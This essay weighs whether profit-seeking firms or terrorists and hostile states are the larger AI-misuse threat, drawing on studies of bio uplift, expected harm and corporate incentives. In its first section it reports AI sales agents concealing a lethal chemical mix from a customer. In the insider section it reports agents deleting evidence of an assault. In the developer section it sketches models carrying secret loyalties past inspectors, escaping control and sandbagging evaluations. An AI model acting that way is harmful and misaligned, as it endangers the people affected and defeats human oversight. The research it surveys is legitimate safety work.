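# Corporate Misuse of AI Compared with Terrorists and Hostile States: Which Threat Is Larger?

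## The two threats and the terms for comparing them

Misuse of artificial intelligence (AI), in the broad sense, is any use of AI systems by people or organisations that wrongs or harms others. Researchers who study it usually picture an outsider, such as a terrorist group, a criminal or a hostile state, that obtains a capable model and uses it to harm people. Others worry more about ordinary companies, which don't need to steal a model or get past its safeguards because they pay for access, and which have a constant incentive to cut corners. The disagreement matters because developers must decide which dangers to test for before they release a model, and a test designed to catch a bomb-maker reveals little about how a company's sales department might misuse it.

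Both kinds of user can work with the same model. A person with no laboratory training might ask it for help growing a dangerous pathogen, and researchers have tested versions of this with volunteers. In one trial, 57 novices worked on biological tasks at a computer, and those with AI help were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists this trial among its predecessors.

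Now suppose a maker of cleaning products uses the model as its sales agent. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *The Missing Red Line*, simulated this with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, instructing it only to maximise revenue. A customer, played by another AI model, asked for something to clean a filthy bathroom. The most expensive product cost $99.99, of which $84 was profit, and combined concentrated bleach with ammonia and hydrochloric acid. In its written reasoning, the model described the product as "a dangerous, potentially lethal cocktail". It then recommended the product, did not mention the hazard, and told the customer to pour it on undiluted and close the door. This is one of the worst transcripts from a test meant to provoke failure. But under the heaviest sales pressure, six of the eight models tested actively harmed or deceived the customer in 17 to 41 per cent of scenarios, while Claude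 Opus 4.5 never did.

The person with the pathogen wants victims. The cleaning company wants $84, and would much prefer a customer who survives to buy again.

Security specialists describe such differences with a threat model, an account of who could cause a harm, by what means, and what stands in the way. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) explain that the threat model for an attacker on an AI system sets out the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), adds the expected damage from each plausible route, so that a developer knows which capabilities to look for. The would-be poisoner lacks knowledge and has to get past the model's refusals, then carry out difficult laboratory work. The cleaning company already has the product, the customers and a contract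 for the model. Its obstacles are the model's training, consumer law and the fear of a scandal. As one safeguard, Shah and colleagues recommend restricting dangerous capabilities to vetted users, but an established company is the sort of user that passes vetting.

### Misuse, accident and what falls between them

By 2019 most writers on AI risk divided it into misuse, in which a person uses AI unethically, most clearly out of malice, and accidents, in which a system behaves in a way nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that this left out structural risk, in which technology changes people's incentives so that even careful and well-meaning people make dangerous choices. Later schemes keep roughly the same categories. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Shah and colleagues list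 four areas because they divide accidents by whether the AI system "knows" that it is doing harm. They warn that the areas overlap and do not cover everything. The sale of the cleaning product, for example, falls between them.

| Risk area | What defines it | The cleaning-product sale |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user means to cause harm, against the developer's intent | The company meant to make a sale |
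| Misalignment | The AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent | True from the developer's side, but the company got the selling it had ordered |
| Mistake | The AI system does not know that its output will cause harm | The model's reasoning named the danger |
| Structural risk | No change in one person's or one system's behaviour would have prevented the harm | A different instruction from the company would probably have prevented it |

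Some evidence supports the last row. When Petrova and Burden replaced the sales target with a neutral instruction, the average score was 1.08 on a scale from 1 (the model protected the customer) to 10 (the model complied fully with harmful orders). Competition may explain why many companies would write the harmful instruction, but each could still choose not to.

The first row is difficult because of how misuse is defined. Shah and colleagues limit the word to cases in which a user intentionally employs the system "to cause harm, against the intent of the developer". They liken this to the definition of malicious use in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), which covers an individual or organisation that deploys or compromises AI "with an aim to undermine the security of another individual, organisation or collective". Companies are organisations,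 so the older definition can include them, but only if they have that aim. Brundage and colleagues also set aside dangers that arise between actors without malice, such as a race in which competitors skimp on safety, though they call these dangers real and urgent.

The newer definition also requires that the use go against the developer's intent. Read literally, this has the odd result that a company cannot misuse a model it trained itself, even by using it to cheat the public, because the company is the developer and intends that use.

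The AI researcher David Krueger objected to calling harms like those in the corporate case accidents. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* and the discussion beneath it, Krueger (2023) wrote that "[a] known side-effect is not an accident" and asked whether people who call a harm "intended" mean that someone sought it or only that someone could foresee it. Rohin Shah, later the first author of the DeepMind paper, replied that the word "accident" excuses nobody, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. Shah is right about ordinary usage, but his reply doesn't answer Krueger's question about intention, which matters more for a threat model than the dispute over blame. If a firm foresees a harm and accepts it, the harm doesn't come from an engineering failure, so better engineering will not remove it.

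In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that engineers had deliberately turned off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to its competitors. They add that the chief executive was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit at the time. Nobody at Uber wanted anyone to die, but someone had decided to take that risk.

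Research that counts companies among possible misusers of AI still tends to divide their conduct between categories. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists corporations with malicious actors and nation states under misuse, but puts companies that accept known risks for profit under a separate heading, as a "risk amplifier" that makes every other danger worse. A single term for both is more useful here. Corporate misuse is the use of AI by a lawful firm, or by people acting for it, that harms others for the firm's gain, whether or not it breaks the law. An external attacker is a terrorist, criminal or hostile state that uses AI to cause harm, or to take something by force or deceit.

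### Two meanings of "insider"

People who worry about companies often speak of "insiders", which can be confusing. In security, an insider is an employee or contractor who uses authorised access against the employer, for example by selling its secrets. AI researchers have adopted this meaning. In 2025, Anthropic tested whether AI agents would blackmail the staff of a fictional company, and presented the results as a warning about insider threats. *I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026) points out that such research looks for dangers to the company that deploys the agent, and sets out to study dangers from that company instead.

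In Rivasseau's scenario, an agent monitors messages at a cryptocurrency firm. An employee finds evidence of fraud, goes to confront the chief executive, and then messages a colleague for help while bleeding in the basement. The chief executive tells the agent that the matter has been dealt with "permanently" and orders it to delete the employee's messages. In January 2026 Rivasseau ran the scenario ten times on each of 16 models. The models deleted the messages in 105 of the 160 runs, and in 85 of those they first reasoned openly about the fraud or the violence. Four models never complied, and one of them, GPT-5.2, tried to get help every time.

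An ordinary insider-threat programme would have found nothing wrong with the agents that complied, because they were acting for the firm. In the argument over corporate misuse, an insider is a person or AI agent with authorised access who acts for the firm and against people outside it or against the law. Criminologists draw a similar line between corporate crime, committed on the firm's behalf, and occupational crime, committed against it.

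### Which corporate harms count

Deleting evidence of an assault is a crime nearly everywhere, but much of the harm companies do to people is not criminal. It helps to distinguish three kinds of corporate harm.

Criminal harm is conduct for which a state can prosecute the firm or its managers, such as fraud or the destruction of evidence. For civil violations, the victim can sue or a regulator can impose a penalty, but nobody goes to prison. The cleaning-product transcript contains likely examples of civil violations. After the sale, the model added an undisclosed $75 fee, enrolled the customer in a weekly subscription, and asked for up to $299 to cancel it. Consumer law in many countries would deal with this through refunds and fines. Whether conduct is treated as criminal can depend on the harm it causes, and a prosecutor might have considered charges if the customer had died from the fumes.

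A company can cause harm without breaking any rule. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested eight models on company documents that contained an ambiguous warning. In one, workplace injuries had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, but the safety coordinator noted that they were still below the level that US rules require a company to record. In another, a chemical's eye-irritation score fell exactly on the line between a stronger and a weaker warning label. When the instructions included a goal of maximising profitability, the models recommended telling the board in 60.5 per cent of cases, compared with 74.4 per cent without that goal, and the share of judgements that dismissed the risk rose by 6.8 percentage points. The instructions did not tell the models to play down safety, and a follow-up test that replaced the profit goal with a safety goal produced no such shift.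 A company that followed the relaxed advice might well have stayed within the law while its workers continued to be injured.

Counting lawful harms as well as crimes may add a great deal to the total for firms, but it adds little to the total for terrorists, criminal gangs and hostile states. Almost everything that terrorists and gangs do is already a crime, and a hostile state's attacks are usually crimes in the country they strike. Lawful harms are also the hardest to judge, because no court has ruled on them and a defender of the firm can say that buyers or workers knew the risk and accepted it. Two people who agree on all the facts may therefore name different threats as the larger if one counts only crimes and the other counts every injury that a company could have avoided.

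### Expected harm and tail risk

Harms of such different sizes need a common measure. The usual one is expected harm, the sum over all possible outcomes of each outcome's probability times its harm:

E(H) = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … + pₙhₙ

Here p₁ is the probability of the first outcome, h₁ is the harm it would do, and so on through the list. In an invented example, defective products sold with AI's help are certain to kill 1,000 people every year, while an engineered epidemic has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in any year and would kill 10 million. The expected harm from the products is 1 × 1,000 = 1,000 deaths a year. The expected harm from the epidemic is the same, since 0.0001 × 10,000,000 = 1,000.

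The two are equal on this measure, but their historical death tolls would usually look very different. Over a century the products kill 100,000 people. The epidemic has about a 1 per cent chance of happening in that time, so about 99 centuries out of 100 would pass with no deaths from it. The part of expected harm that comes from rare, very large events is called tail risk, and past death tolls are a poor guide to it. Small errors of judgement also matter far more for tail risk. If the true chance of the epidemic is 1 in 1,000 a year rather than 1 in 10,000, its expected harm is ten times that of the products, and hardly anyone can tell those two probabilities apart with confidence.

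Some researchers would not treat the two threats as equal even if the numbers were certain. Grey and Segerie report the argument that preventing the very worst outcomes should take priority because humanity could not recover from them and learn. Ten million deaths would fall far short of such an outcome. Harding and Kirk-Giannini disagree, holding that AI safety should weigh every effort to reduce harm on its merits and give catastrophes no special standing. Comparing the threats by expected harm is closer to their position, though a large enough risk of extreme outcomes can still account for most of the total.

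### Uplift

The relevant measure for comparing the two threats is uplift, the amount by which AI increases an actor's ability to do harm. Comparing total harm would attribute too much to AI, because firms sold dangerous products and terrorists killed people long before chatbots existed.

Organizations define "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research institute RAND applies the word to any gain in human performance from access to AI, the UK AI Safety Institute ties it to harmful tasks and bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for improvement from one model to the next. The definition of "without AI" varies less. One developer's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), requires uplift beyond "other publicly available research or tools", so repeating what a search engine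 would have found does not count. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) expresses uplift as a ratio, U = HAI / H, the performance of people with AI divided by that of people without it, so a ratio of 1 means that AI made no difference.

The amount of harm AI adds depends on how much harm each group would cause without it, as well as on the proportional increase. Suppose, with invented figures again, that corporate misconduct kills 1,000 people a year without AI and 1,050 with it, while attackers kill 10 without it and 110 with it. Firms cause far more deaths in total, but AI adds 50 deaths to their figure and 100 to the attackers', so the attackers are the larger AI threat. If the starting figure for firms were 10,000, the same 5 per cent increase would add 500 deaths and make firms the larger AI threat, even though AI had made the attackers eleven times as deadly.

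The existing experiments measure only parts of this sum. The novices' 4.16 measures accuracy at a computer, but an attack also takes materials, manual skill and the will to go through with it. In the same list of trials, one in a real laboratory with eight participants found no evidence of uplift, and another with ten favoured the group with AI but was too small to be conclusive. On the corporate side, Petrova and Burden and So kept the model the same and changed its instructions, which shows how a profit target affects an AI agent. Neither gave a human salesperson or safety officer the same instructions, and a human might have hidden the hazard too.

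## The case that profit-seeking firms are the larger threat

Writers who hold that companies are the more dangerous users of AI seldom lay out the argument step by step, but most rely on some of these six premises:

1. Lawful firms vastly outnumber terrorist groups and hostile states, and the big ones are rich.
2. They get the best models on the market by contract, so they don't need to steal one or find a way round its safeguards.
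3. Their motive is constant. A firm has to make money every quarter, while very few people ever want to kill strangers.
4. The harm falls on many scattered victims, each of whom may lose too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile.
5. Outsiders are bad at detecting the harm, because the firm holds the evidence.
6. Firms have a bad record, above all in industries such as tobacco and oil.

Those who accept all six conclude that firms will do more expected harm with AI than external attackers will.

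The number of firms matters because small harms add up. Suppose, with invented figures, that a million firms use AI agents and one in a thousand of them uses its agents to cheat the public out of $1 million a year. The total is $1 billion a year, though few of the cases would get much news coverage. A terrorist group would need an exceptionally destructive attack to do as much damage. A criminal gang running online scams might not, since it can also commit many small thefts.

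Different kinds of evidence test different parts of the argument. Estimates of the cost of corporate crime, and counts of the people killed by corporate misconduct and by deliberate attacks, test the claim about firms' record. Experiments in which AI agents receive harmful orders show whether a contract is enough to get a model's help, since a model may refuse a paying customer too. Recorded incidents show how often the profit motive has led companies to do harm with AI. Fines, lawsuits and prosecutions show whether scattered victims get any redress and how much wrongdoing the authorities detect. Firms are clearly numerous, but the share of them that would misuse AI is much harder to establish.

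The claims about detection and the past record are in tension. If outsiders rarely discover corporate harm, the known record understates it, and a person convinced of the view can dismiss any reassuring figure. But tobacco is a familiar example because scientists, journalists and courts eventually found out what the companies had done. The claim about access to models has a similar difficulty, since a contract with a leading developer distinguishes a firm from a terrorist cell but not from a hostile state with its own AI companies.

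### Where the argument comes from

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a taxonomy of AI risks to whole societies, gives corporate harm its own category. It sorts harms using a series of yes-or-no questions about the people who created the AI system. Is one group, such as a company, accountable for it? Did that group expect a major effect on society? Did it expect a substantial risk? Did it intend harm? Was it acting for a state?

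A company that would answer yes to the first three questions and no to the fourth is guilty of "willful indifference". It allows widespread harm "as a side effect of a primary goal like profit or influence". Intended harm counts as criminal weaponisation, or as state weaponisation if the creators act for a government. Critch and Russell ask separately whether harm was intended and whether it was foreseeable, which addresses Krueger's complaint that people confuse the two. Their questions concern an AI system's creators, though, so they are harder to apply to a company that merely rents a model, like the seller of cleaning products.

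Critch and Russell illustrate wilful indifference with a story about a technology firm, X-corp, whose software automatically tests changes to its product and keeps those that attract users. The software learns to make users create problems for each other that only X-corp's tools can solve. Some employees complain, but the firm keeps putting off changing a profitable strategy. One of them gets a non-profit organisation to carry out an audit. The auditors cannot understand the testing system, which no regulation requires X-corp to make intelligible, and they find no fault. The story is fiction, so it does not show how often such things happen. It does show how the premises could reinforce one another, since managers ignore their staff's warnings for the sake of profit and nobody else can prove the harm because the software is opaque.

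As precedents, Critch and Russell cite the oil industry, which has interfered with regulators in many countries, and the tobacco industry, which was hard to regulate for many years. They suggest that an unchecked AI industry could behave the same way, only faster. *TASRA* supports treating companies as a distinct threat, but not as the largest one, because it does not rank its six types of risk by size.

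The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang had made a broader comparison six years earlier. Prominent technologists were warning that a superintelligent AI might pursue a trivial goal at everyone else's expense. Chiang (2017) replied in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* that they were describing their own companies. He thought corporations, like such an AI, lacked insight, the ability to notice when one has got carried away in pursuit of a goal. Salon (2017) quoted his conclusion that Silicon Valley's capitalists had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image".

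In a 2023 essay for the *New Yorker*, Chiang compared AI to the management consultancy McKinsey. Executives who want to cut jobs can hire consultants and then say they are only following advice, and Chiang expected them to use AI the same way. According to a profile in TIME, he argued that without structural economic change AI would worsen inequality, weaken workers and "fortify a tech oligarchy". Most of this would be legal, so it adds to the case against firms only if lawful harms count.

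The psychiatrist Scott Alexander answered the 2017 essay in a post on his blog Slate Star Codex, *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He agreed that corporations and future AI systems could both pursue a goal while ignoring most of what people value, but he objected to using the likeness as evidence that fears of AI are absurd. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, he wrote, and nobody concludes from this that such plants are impossible. One reader commented that Chiang's subject was capitalism, and that his warning about it could be right whether or not AI was dangerous. That seems a fair defence, but Alexander also wrote that politics optimises for electability just as relentlessly as capitalism does for money, which is a stronger objection to the corporate case. If single-mindedness is what makes an institution dangerous, companies are not unusual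 in having it, and the comparison gives no reason to rank them above hostile states.

More recent defences are just as hard to turn into a ranking. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports on two weeks of attempts to make AI agents misbehave. Its ethics statement describes "an alternative ethical perspective" in which the most urgent harms come from "powerful state and corporate actors" whose AI does exactly what they want, in surveillance, control of information, the automation of work and military force. Supporters of this view would set priorities by present likelihood and incentives as well as by the size of the worst case. The statement is often close to the six premises, but it groups companies with states, contrasts both with AI that goes wrong by itself, and leaves out terrorists.

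A claim about AI misuse also needs an account of uplift, meaning what AI adds to a firm's ability to do harm, and the six premises don't provide one. The premise about access to models establishes only that firms can get AI, and the other five would be equally true of firms that didn't use it. The computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini does offer an account. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (Carlini, 2025), an essay from the week between leaving Google and joining Anthropic, he predicts that companies will replace staff with "AI employees" that cost much less and never object to an unethical request. A person who has to spy on others may find the work creepy, refuse to do it or tell the press. Carlini expects that a model will carry on with it.

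Four of the 16 models in Rivasseau's test refused every time to delete the evidence of an assault. But a few such models will not protect the public if a firm can switch to one that refuses less often for about the same price.

Carlini thinks it entirely plausible that unreliable AI systems will do a billion dollars of damage spread over a few hundred million people. With 300 million victims, that is about $3.33 each, and hardly anyone would sue over so little. He is writing about mistakes, such as those made by systems that screen tenants or job applicants and reject people without giving a reason. The mistakes become corporate misuse when a firm knows about them and keeps the system because it is cheap. The same essay also warns of criminals who use AI for fraud, governments that use it for mass surveillance and, if models improve enough, individuals who use it to make biological weapons.

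Few writers therefore explicitly defend the full claim, and none of them compares an estimate of the expected harm from firms with one for attackers.

### When the firm is the developer

A narrower version of the argument concerns only frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Dario Amodei, who runs one of them, Anthropic, published an essay on the dangers of powerful AI, *The Adolescence of Technology*, in January 2026. He writes that people should worry about large, established actors using AI to seize power, probably a good deal more than about individuals or small groups using it to destroy. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the most severe threat among those actors, followed by democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres and, in fourth place, AI companies.

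Amodei includes AI companies because they control the data centres, understand the models best and in some cases reach tens or hundreds of millions of people every day. They could, he says, "brainwash" those users. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) highlighted the essay's argument that so much money and power will tempt the leaders of AI companies to play down risks and hide warning signs. In a podcast interview reported by Fortune (2026), Amodei said he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power had become concentrated, "almost overnight, almost by accident".

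A chief executive who calls his own industry a danger has little obvious reason to exaggerate. Still, his list only partly supports the case that companies are the larger threat, because he ranks powerful institutions above terrorists but three kinds of state above AI companies. He explains that companies lack "the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state", so much of what they would have to do to build an autocracy would be illegal or at least very suspicious.

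Even dictators depend on other people, because they need soldiers to fight for them and officials to carry out their orders. People's reluctance to obey illegal or immoral commands has long limited what rulers can do. Forethought, a research organisation, argues in its report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this limit for a company's leader once the technology surpasses the best human experts at such things as weapons design, strategy and hacking.

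A coup led from inside a company might begin with a model that can do AI research. The chief executive could gradually replace the human researchers with copies of the model that obey only the chief executive, leaving no human colleague who could refuse an order or alert a journalist. The copies would then be told to build a secret loyalty to the chief executive into the next generation of models, and each generation would pass it on to the next. Eventually the armed forces might buy the company's models to control robots and drones. Military inspectors may well miss the secret loyalty, especially if the company's AI is far ahead of anything they can use to examine it. The chief executive could then order the models to seize power. They would not need to control the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening.

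Secrecy would make all this easier. Companies use new models internally for months before releasing them, and when Forethought published its report in April 2025, no rule required them to tell the public what those models could do. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, warns that a model used in its developer's own research might escape control, and that a company might accumulate power without anyone outside noticing. A few months' delay does not matter much while progress is slow. But if AI greatly speeds up its own development, the public model that outsiders can examine could be far less capable than the ones the company uses internally.

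These possibilities mean that corporate misuse of AI could be catastrophic in a way that ordinary fraud is not. A fraudulent company cannot take more from its victims than they own, and more people have a reason to investigate as the fraud grows. A successful coup would have no comparable limit. Forethought suggests that its leaders might use AI to stay in power indefinitely, and that a coup in the country with the most advanced AI could eventually give them control over the rest of the world.

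How much the tail adds to expected harm depends on how likely a chain of events is. One company has to get far ahead, and its leader has to gain sole control of the best model, build in a secret loyalty, get the model into the armed forces undetected and decide to use it. If each of these five steps has an even chance once the earlier ones have happened, the probability of the whole chain is 0.5⁵, or 1 in 32. If each has a one in ten chance, the probability is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. There are no past cases to show which figure is closer. Forethought gives no overall probability, and it describes other routes, such as hacking military robots or secretly building a private force, so this chain accounts for only part of the total risk.

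The argument about developers resembles the argument about ordinary firms only in that the people misusing AI have authorised access to it and their misuse is hard to detect. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and the motive for a coup is power instead of profit. A leader who seized power might well do so at the shareholders' expense, making the company one of the victims. Evidence of widespread fraud is therefore not evidence that a coup is likely, and someone who finds a coup far-fetched can still think that ordinary firms are the larger threat.

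Governments are also a possible source of this danger. Forethought lists heads of state and military officials alongside the leaders of AI projects as people who might stage an AI-enabled coup, without ranking them by likelihood. In its most detailed scenario, the man who takes over the United States runs a government project that has absorbed the country's frontier AI development. Forethought also acknowledges that a foreign adversary could plant a secret loyalty in another country's models.

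### What holds companies back

Companies need customers who can pay, courts that enforce contracts and staff who turn up for work. Most would lose heavily in a disaster that a terrorist would welcome, which is a good reason to expect that few will knowingly risk one. They have less reason to avoid harm that is slow or scattered. The tobacco industry, for example, profited for decades from products that killed its customers.

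Critch and Russell also imagine a world in which companies no longer depend on people. In their "production web" story, competing companies automate management and then almost every other job, until firms in construction, freight, manufacturing and other industries can supply each other without human involvement. The firms then have no commercial reason to protect people, and they eventually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen. Critch and Russell classify this as diffusion of responsibility rather than wilful indifference, because no single firm is to blame. The story rests on several large assumptions, including that governments fail to intervene for a long time. But anyone who relies on companies' self-interest to protect people has to assume that profits will keep depending on human workers and customers.

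Rival firms and governments are a second restraint. Forethought accepts that a small group would still find it hard to take over a country if everyone had access to similar AI, and thinks the danger is significantly higher if there is only one leading developer. It doubts the competition will last. By April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a difficult test of scientific knowledge, and Forethought expected rising costs to leave fewer serious competitors. The same three companies make the strongest public models at the end of 2026, so no single winner has emerged.

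Governments could weaken this restraint while trying to protect the public from attackers. Forethought points out that a state worried about terrorists or foreign rivals getting hold of powerful models might merge AI development into one secure project. That would make theft harder, but it would also remove the competitors who could keep the project's leaders in check.

Amodei thinks ordinary corporate governance is unlikely to be enough for AI companies, because it is designed to protect shareholders and prevent familiar abuses such as fraud. He suggests that companies publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware, not to let individuals use huge amounts of computing power without accountability, and not to use their products as propaganda. Such promises do little good unless someone outside the company can check them.

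In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. The company likened them to the examiners who work inside large banks. It cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

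A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its findings independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

X-corp's auditors had far less access than this. A company would find it much harder to hide an unusually powerful model from people who work alongside its staff than from a regulator who reads its published reports. A determined chief executive is harder to guard against, because an assessor with an employee's access may not see what executives conceal from employees. Forethought recommends security measures that hold even against senior executives. Unlike bank examiners, who have legal authority, these assessors are present because the companies agreed to admit them. They also assess developers,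 so they do not protect against a firm that buys a model and uses it to cheat its customers.

Employees may notice wrongdoing before any assessor, and a dispute at OpenAI has raised doubts about how freely they can speak up. On 9 October 2026 the company announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found breaches of its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

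The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says that the company objected to the manner of communicating with METR, and that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

Judging between these accounts is hard without knowing what information the researchers shared. If they are right, OpenAI punished the kind of contact through which outsiders learn about unreleased models, while if OpenAI is right, it enforced the sort of confidentiality rule that most companies have. Either way, OpenAI wrote the rules about what its staff could tell an evaluator and then decided whether they had broken them. Since November, METR has had its own formal agreement with OpenAI and depends less on what individual researchers will pass on,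 but OpenAI can still remove confidential material from what METR publishes.

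## The case that terrorists and hostile states are the larger threat

People who consider terrorists and hostile states a larger threat than companies start from motive. A company that causes harm does so in pursuit of profit and has no reason to choose the most harmful option, while an attacker often does. Suppose, with invented figures, that there are ten ways to misuse a model, and that nine would kill one person each and the tenth would kill 1,000. A company that picked one for reasons unrelated to the death toll would kill about 101 people on average. An attacker who could identify the deadliest and carry it out would kill 1,000. Attackers also look for gaps in defences, so a safeguard that blocks nine routes out of ten protects much less against them than against carelessness.

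Punishment also deters some attackers less than it deters companies. Fines and prison mean little to a terrorist who expects to die in the attack, and a hostile state can shelter its hackers from foreign courts.

The argument is much stronger for infectious disease, because a pathogen keeps spreading without further effort from the person who released it. If everyone who catches it infects two others, a single case leads to more than 1,000 new cases in the tenth round of infection and more than a million in the twentieth. A company with a dangerous product would have to sell it a million times to reach as many people.

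One successful biological attack could do more harm than decades of fraud. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, uses a central estimate of 2.5 million deaths for an engineered epidemic and treats 12,000 deaths as equivalent to about $100 billion. At that rate, the epidemic would cost about $21 trillion, which fraud costing $1 trillion a year would take about two decades to match.

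The classic statement of this view is *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside. They argue that when many people have access to a dangerous technology, it takes only one of them to cause a disaster, and that in biology the attacker has the advantage. They cite an estimate that 30,000 people can already create new pathogens, and expect the chance of a catastrophic attack to rise in proportion to that number as AI increases it. But their account of malicious use also warns of companies that use AI to manipulate customers and dominate politics, and of governments that respond to terrorism by putting AI in the hands of a few.

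The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 experts contributed, is more cautious. According to a summary by Inside Privacy, it found that AI can produce laboratory instructions and help troubleshoot experiments, but that nobody knows how much this raises the real-world risk, because biological and chemical weapons are hard to make. Several developers nevertheless strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, their tests could not rule out that new models would give novices meaningful help, which is a weaker finding than evidence that the models do help.

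### What AI adds in the laboratory

The best evidence on novices comes from a randomised trial that Active Site, a non-profit, ran in the summer of 2025 and that is reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience. Half could use the internet but no AI, while the others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks, participants worked with a harmless virus on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The organisers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but did not teach participants how to do the tasks.

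Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks.

AI seemed to help with parts of the work. In the task of growing human cells, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, about six days sooner than the other group, where 55.3 per cent did. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the other group. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have lowered the success rate by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

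The models often recommended the wrong materials or produced incorrect genetic sequences, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells than people who used it less. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The trial was also less informative than its size suggests. Its designers had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Because so few participants succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It shows that the models of mid-2025 did not give beginners the skills of a virologist, but it does not rule out a moderate effect. A real attacker would also have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, which the participants did not have to do.

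Results from tasks done at a computer look much more alarming. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices' accuracy rose by a factor of 4.16 with AI. This figure appears to be an odds ratio, since the study gives its margin of error in that form. Accuracy itself rose from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, a factor of about three and a half.

Even this smaller gain did not carry over to the laboratory. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, as METR (2026) points out in a post on the lessons of Active Site's trial. Yet the novices in that trial, who had access to o3, completed the core tasks no more often than people without it.

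The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, has reported stronger effects. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable protocol for recreating a virus as those using only the internet. The institute checked this in a real laboratory. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) also describes novices who used AI and succeeded at hard laboratory tasks. Such successes alone do not prove that AI helped, because five of Active Site's novices managed the core tasks without it.

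Developers have since found it harder to reassure people about newer models. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) collects their published results. The best models score about 52 per cent on a virology test, while experts average about 22 per cent. One developer called the biological uplift from its model "modest", but another wrote that it had become "less clear" whether its model fell below a higher danger threshold. Models also increasingly detect when they are being tested, and may then perform below their real ability.

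Some of these evaluations can settle little. For example, in a small trial from November 2026, the AI company Reflection tested whether its new model, Beam, would help a novice plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than an existing model, Kimi K3. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that nine of the ten people using Beam and eight of the ten using Kimi scored zero. No group worked without AI, so the trial can help estimate the extra risk from releasing Beam, but not how much either model helps.

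### What forecasters expect

Experiments on novices do not give the probability of an epidemic, so researchers have asked experts to estimate it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a 2025 survey of 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert estimated a 0.3 per cent chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The estimate rose to 1.5 per cent if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

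Based on these figures, the expected toll is at least 300 deaths a year without the new capability and at least 1,500 with it. Both numbers would be far higher if a typical epidemic of this kind killed millions.

Most of the experts surveyed thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. The institute, working with the biosecurity group SecureBio, then found that o3 had already matched them by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers imply a risk of about 1.5 per cent from that point.

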